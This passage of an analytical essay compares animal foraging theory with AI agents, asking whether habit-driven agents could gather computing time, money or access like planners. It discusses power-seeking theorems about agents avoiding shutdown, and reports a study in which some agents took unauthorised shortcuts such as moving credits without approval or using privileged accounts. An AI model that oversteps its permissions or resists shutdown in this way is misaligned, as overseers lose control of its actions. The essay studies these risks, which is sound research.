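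Sokoban also suits this kind of planning unusually well. The whole board is visible, every move has a predictable result, and the network has a separate set of numbers for each square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

The DeepMind agents had much less reason to learn to plan, because the standard patch problem doesn't require looking ahead and leaving at the wrong moment never ruins the rest of the episode. They probably did not plan, but nobody has run this kind of test on them. An experimenter could start by finding the pattern of activity that predicts departure and adding it to the network early in a visit. If the agent then left, the pattern would be part of its leaving mechanism. Showing that the agent plans would also require evidence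 that it represents what would happen if it stayed.

### Language models in resource-gathering tasks

Large language models, which learn mainly from text, can attempt a foraging task without being trained on it. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed such models in a 30-by-30 grid with scattered energy sources. Each model saw the 5-by-5 area around it. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying put used 1. A model that ran out of energy died.

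Models that received the positions of nearby energy sources as coordinates gathered two to three times as much energy as when they received a map made of text characters. The best model, GPT-4.1, gathered almost 3,000 units in 200 steps. All the models made more long-distance movements than a random walker would, but so would almost any forager that heads for visible food.

*LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) made a more demanding comparison, between a language model and a rule based on harvester ants. Under the rule, simulated robots search an arena, carry items back to a central zone, and then either return to a good site, follow another robot's marker or search somewhere new. In the modified version, each robot queried GPT-5-mini about where to go next. After 60 seconds without a find, and every 30 seconds after that, the robot also queried it about whether to give up.

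The researchers tested both versions in 36 combinations of team size, arena size and arrangement of items, with ten trials of each. The language model's robots collected more in 33 of them, and the average improvement was 70 percent. The improvement was greatest where items were clumped.

| Arrangement of items | Average improvement over the ant rule |
| --- | --- |
| Equal clusters | 142% |
| Clusters of very different sizes | 49% |
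| Random scatter | 19% |

The ant rule was at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues had tuned its seven settings for only one of the 36 combinations. They estimate that tuning it for all 36 would have taken about 21,600 hours of simulation. The language model could also return to a remembered site after an unsuccessful search, which the ant rule could not do. The model coped better with unfamiliar conditions than a rule with fixed settings, but a rule with the same extra option and a sensible time limit might have closed much of the gap.

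Language models also differ from people in how they find out which source is best, the problem the great tits faced at two feeders. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) tests both on repeated choices between options with uncertain rewards. Basic language models explored more randomly than people and used less directed exploration, which means choosing an option because little is known about it. Models that reason in writing before answering could behave much like people when the rewards were stable, but they showed almost no directed exploration when the rewards changed over time.

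### Models that keep searching a failed source

The closest of these tests to patch leaving uses information instead of food. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven language-model agents questions to answer with a search tool, and secretly made the tool return irrelevant text. Each agent had eight actions. The tool failed throughout some trials and recovered after one to three failures in others, so giving up at the first bad result was a poor policy.

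The agents whose judgments the researchers recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7 percent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped at that point on only one of 284 questions, although it answered 114 of them correctly when the researchers forced it to stop.

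Telling the agents how many actions they had did not fix this. The smaller models then tended to wait for the last action before answering. When the researchers doubled the limit to 16, these models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth without getting more of them right. They behaved like a forager that leaves when a timer runs out, regardless of what it has found.

Zhang and colleagues then added a fixed giving-up rule to the software that runs the agent. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, it could only answer. A useful result reset the count, just as finding food resets the clock under a giving-up-time rule. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over six patterns of tool failure.

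| Agent | On its own | With the giving-up rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that partly followed the evidence without help, and its improvement was not statistically significant. The rule worked about as well when the agents' judgment was replaced by a simple program that labeled a result useless if it shared few words with the question.

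In most of these trials, staying too long had no direct penalty until the agents ran out of actions. One version was closer to leaving a patch, because the agents could switch to a slower backup tool that worked. When the main tool failed throughout, the two Qwen3 models switched after the first useless result. By the fourth action, Qwen2.5-7B had switched on only 49 percent of questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 17 percent. Llama's success rate was 5 percent, compared with 50 percent when the main tool worked.

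None of these experiments compares how long a language model stays at a source with the best length of stay under the marginal value theorem. An experimenter could do that by giving a model a source that gradually yields fewer useful results, charging it for every search and every switch, and varying the charge for switching. The theorem would then give the best length of stay for each charge, as it does for a starling at each distance from its nest.

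## Could AI agents gather resources like planners without planning

The agents that DeepMind trained on two patches stayed for roughly the best length of time, and they probably did so without planning. Wasps, ants and squirrels also gather plenty of food without any sign that they compare possible futures. These cases suggest an argument about AI agents that handle real resources, such as a program that runs a company's computing jobs:

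1. In a stable setting, a well-tuned rule can gather about as much as a planner.
2. Reinforcement learning tunes an agent's habits by strengthening whatever earned reward.
3. In many tasks, an agent earns more reward if it first gains money, computing power or access to other systems. Training on those tasks will strengthen habits of gaining them.
4. An agent guided by such habits could therefore gather these resources about as well as a planner, at least in settings like those of its training.

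The foraging models support the first step, since in one simulated habitat a simple rule with ideal settings matched a forager that tracked probabilities. The third step is less certain because it depends on what the training tasks reward. The conclusion covers only how much an agent could gather, not whether it would take more than its users want.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Each day an agent reserves computing time for jobs that are equally likely to need any amount from 0 to 100 hours. Each hour it falls short loses $4 through delay, and each hour it reserves but doesn't use wastes $1. With a reserve of r hours, the average daily loss is

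4(100 − r)²/200 + r²/200.

This is lowest, at $40, when r is 80. A planner that knows the odds can calculate that.

An agent with a simple habit can also reach the planner's reserve. It raises its reserve by 2 hours after a day when it ran short and lowers it by half an hour after any other day. The increases and decreases balance when it runs short on one day in five, which again means a reserve of 80 hours. The reserve keeps fluctuating around that level, so the average loss is about 1 percent higher than the planner's. The agent doesn't estimate the odds or predict what a larger reserve would do. But the sizes of its two adjustments have to be set somehow, and in this argument training sets them.

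### Goals or bundles of habits

Many arguments that AI could be catastrophic rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money or staying switched on, help with almost any goal, so a planner would have a reason to seek power whatever its goal. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* links an interest in controlling everything to utility maximisation, always choosing the action that scores best on a single measure of how good outcomes are.

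Some writers doubt that training produces agents of this kind. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the routines that led to it, such as grabbing trash that appears in the middle of the robot's view. The robot becomes good at collecting trash, but getting the button pressed need not become its goal. Turner limits the claim to a family of model-free methods that includes PPO.

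That essay leaves open what else a trained agent might want. Shard theory, a research programme that Alex Turner started with Quintin Pope, describes an agent as a collection of "shards", learned influences on its decisions that become active in particular contexts. Some people infer that such an agent is less likely to seek power, because no single goal drives it in every situation.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that highly capable agents will probably plan, because planning is a flexible way to solve many kinds of task. Model-free training doesn't prevent this, as the Sokoban network showed. They add that an agent without plans could still be dangerous, because training selects habits for their usefulness, and useful habits may include harmful ways of gaining power. They suggest that many people would take control of humanity if they could do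 so securely, and that some might do so out of learned habit.

Nobody can check that example. Foraging provides better evidence for the second reply, because biologists have measured how much animals gather with simple rules. It also shows that the reply holds only if the habit has worked in circumstances like the present ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that agents guided by habits may be less prone to extreme power-seeking, though they say this needs testing in complex environments.

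### Can training find a good habit?

An agent gets little benefit from a rule if it can't find the settings that make the rule work well. Kilpatrick and El Hady's model-free learner fell well short of the best rule, and PPO stayed far too long in its patches. One reason is that settings near a flat optimum perform almost equally well, which makes the best one hard to learn. In the computing example, reserving 90 hours instead of 80 adds only $2.50 to the average daily loss, while the loss on a single day ranges from $0 to $80 or more. An agent comparing average losses would need about 1,500 days at each setting to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

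For an AI agent, though, 1,500 days may take only minutes in a simulation. Developers can also copy a well-tuned agent, so each copy starts with good settings, much as a wasp inherits its tendency to stay. Because the optimum is flat, the agent doesn't need the exact best setting. An agent that adjusts its habit after every shortage learns faster than one that only compares totals, because each shortage shows which way to adjust.

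This is a good reply for tasks that developers can simulate cheaply and accurately. It is weaker for slow, rare tasks, such as gaining control of a company over several years. An agent would get little practice at these, and the reward would come long after most of the actions that earned it.

### When costs change

Even a well-tuned habit may stop working when conditions change. When travel became easier or harder, foragers with fixed rules lost more than a tenth of their attainable intake. The table shows what happens to the computing agent if it keeps reserving 80 hours when unused hours become cheaper or more expensive.

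| Waste per unused hour | Best reserve | Average daily loss at best reserve | Average daily loss at 80 hours | Extra loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.50 | 89 hours | $22 | $24 | 8% |
| $1 | 80 hours | $40 | $40 | 0% |
| $2 | 67 hours | $67 | $72 | 8% |
| $4 | 50 hours | $100 | $136 | 36% |
| $8 | 33 hours | $133 | $264 | 98% |

The agent copes well if the price halves or doubles, but if the price increases eightfold, it loses nearly twice as much as it would with the best reserve. A planner that reads the new price list can adjust the same day.

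However, a habit can adapt. If the agent scales each adjustment to how much the mistake cost, its upward and downward steps become equal at $4 per unused hour, and the reserve drifts down towards 50 hours. With steps of 2 hours, it would take about six weeks to get within 5 hours of that level. The agent would lose money in the meantime, but it wouldn't need to plan. A language model might respond even faster to a price in its instructions, but this alone wouldn't show whether it had planned or had learned to buy less when prices rise.

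Slow adjustment is a bigger handicap when people are trying to stop the agent. A company can close an agent's accounts, revoke its access and then block whatever it tries next, whereas a flower patch doesn't change to thwart a particular bee. A planner could anticipate some of these moves, but an agent without planning would adjust only after each loss. The argument that such an agent could gather resources like a planner is therefore weakest when it faces active opposition.

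### Where gathering stops

Animals' foraging rules usually include a way to stop. A wasp's tendency to stay in a patch fades, and many harvester ant colonies send out fewer foragers on dry days. An AI agent may not acquire anything similar and could then waste effort, like the language models that kept querying a failed search tool.

Training can produce a stopping condition if continuing lowers the agent's reward. Turner gives the example of a person learning not to buy pizza when mostly full. Developers can also add a stopping rule from outside, as Zhang and colleagues did for their search agents.

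But the marginal value theorem covers when a forager should move to the next patch, not when it should stop foraging altogether. An animal stops because it is full, is in danger or has something better to do. An AI agent doesn't get full on money or computing time, so it could become very good at leaving poor sources without ever learning to limit how much it gathers in total.

In the computing example, the $1 wasted on each unused hour sets that limit. If unused hours were free and the agent scaled its adjustments to its losses, the reserve would rise to 100 hours and stay there, even if the jobs later halved in size. The agent would still do its own task well, but other users couldn't use the hours it was holding. A missing stopping condition can therefore make a habit more dangerous without making the agent worse at gathering.

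Planners can also lack a limit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build agents with open-ended goals. Replacing a planner's goal with habits would make an agent safer in this respect only if the habits had limits.

### Familiar resources and new kinds of power

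A honeybee gathers the same kind of food as its ancestors did, but an agent that set out to gain power over people might have to do things it had never practised, such as exploiting a gap in a new law. Training can only strengthen what an agent has tried. Turner similarly argues that training won't necessarily lead a real agent to the most rewarding action, because it can't try every action, since some would destroy it. A planner, by contrast, can work out an untried route from what it knows about the world.

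How much this matters depends on whether the new route consists of familiar steps. Suppose the route takes ten steps, each with four options and only one right. An agent that picks at random completes it about once in a million attempts. An agent that picks the right option out of habit 90 percent of the time completes it in 35 percent of attempts.

Language models probably have many habits for gathering resources, because their training text describes many ways of gaining money and influence. Habits may also spread beyond the tasks that produced them. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that training may favour patterns of thought that apply widely, because more situations reinforce them. Getting extra resources before starting a task could be one of those patterns. This is a reason to expect general habits, but it doesn't show that they have formed.

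But an agent that combines familiar steps in a new order, chosen by predicting where that order leads, is planning. The reply may show that the agent is dangerous, but not that it is dangerous without planning. The argument from foragers therefore covers resources an agent has used before, such as computing time, money and accounts. For new routes to power, the risk depends mainly on whether capable agents plan, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect them to.

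### Do planners seek power by default?

An agent that behaves like a planner is more worrying if planners generally tend to seek power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what we could predict about an agent's choices knowing nothing about its goals. Tarsney assumes the agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes. In some choices, an agent with random goals is more likely to pick the option that gives it more power.

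In many other choices, power doesn't predict which option an agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. The table shows what two agents would get from each option.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it favours one |
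| --- | --- | --- |
| Likes every outcome but one | 100% | 83% |
| Likes only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

The first agent should rule out the outcome it dislikes, and the second should favour the one it likes. A measure of which option gives more power can predict an agent's choice only if it takes some account of the agent's goals.

Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Being able to bring about almost any outcome would tempt most agents of this kind. The evidence from foragers is least useful in that case, because no agent will have practised gaining near-absolute power.

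In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe requires, is that many agents would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that money helps with many human goals, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

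Thorstad also criticises a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, which implies that under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, the best policy keeps options open, usually by avoiding shutdown. But if a designer replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent could never leave, the same reasoning would predict that most agents would choose to enter it. If a clever agent would not be fooled by this, then counting options is a poor way to predict what it will do. Training also doesn't assign values at random.

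*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theorem to agents that don't choose optimally. The result depends on whether an agent is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. For example, suppose developers can direct an agent to any of five outcomes, and four of them require it to stay switched on. Four of the five settings then produce an agent that avoids shutdown, whether it plans or follows habits. Thorstad's objection applies here too, because the count is weak evidence of how agents will behave if developers nearly always choose the fifth setting.

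To support the view that advanced systems would understand what people want, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence about how an agent would act, since Zhang and colleagues' agents kept using a search tool after calling its results useless.

### Evidence from current agents

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether AI agents take resources or resist shutdown while doing ordinary office and computing work. In one of their seven tasks, an agent faced a budget shortfall and could move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could submit a computing job under a more privileged account than its assigned one. Every task had an official procedure, and the researchers varied the conditions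 in eight ways, for example by blocking that procedure or by allowing the shortcut.

Ten models completed 1,680 runs and took a shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

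A planner would behave this way because it would see that only the shortcut could complete the task, but so would an agent with a habit of trying another tool when one fails. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the action alone doesn't show whether an agent acted for instrumental reasons or from learned associations. They scored the agents' actions rather than their written reasoning, partly because that reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

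Two of the eight conditions offer a more informative comparison, because the rules allow the shortcut in both but it helps with the task in only one. A planner should use the shortcut much more often when it helps, whereas a crude habit triggered by seeing available credits should appear in both conditions. But a subtler habit that responds to signs of usefulness would still look like planning. The tasks are also short, so they test single acts of taking, not whether an agent keeps accumulating resources over weeks.

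In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask more broadly whether very capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They measure how much of a model's error comes from variation between repeated attempts and how much from a steady bias. The effect of model size differed between experiments, so they doubt that making models larger will alone remove erratic errors. They expect AI to cause accidents sometimes, but think consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal is less likely.

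Erratic agents would probably be poor at accumulating resources, but a consistent agent needn't have a goal. Suppose an agent reserves an average of 90 hours of computing time a day when 80 would be best, with a standard deviation of 5. Its squared bias is 100 and its variance is 25, so only 20 percent of its squared error is erratic. Another agent averages the correct 80 hours with a standard deviation of 11, so all of its error is erratic. Only the first reserves too much on average, by about 3,650 hours a year, and a badly tuned habit would be enough to cause this.
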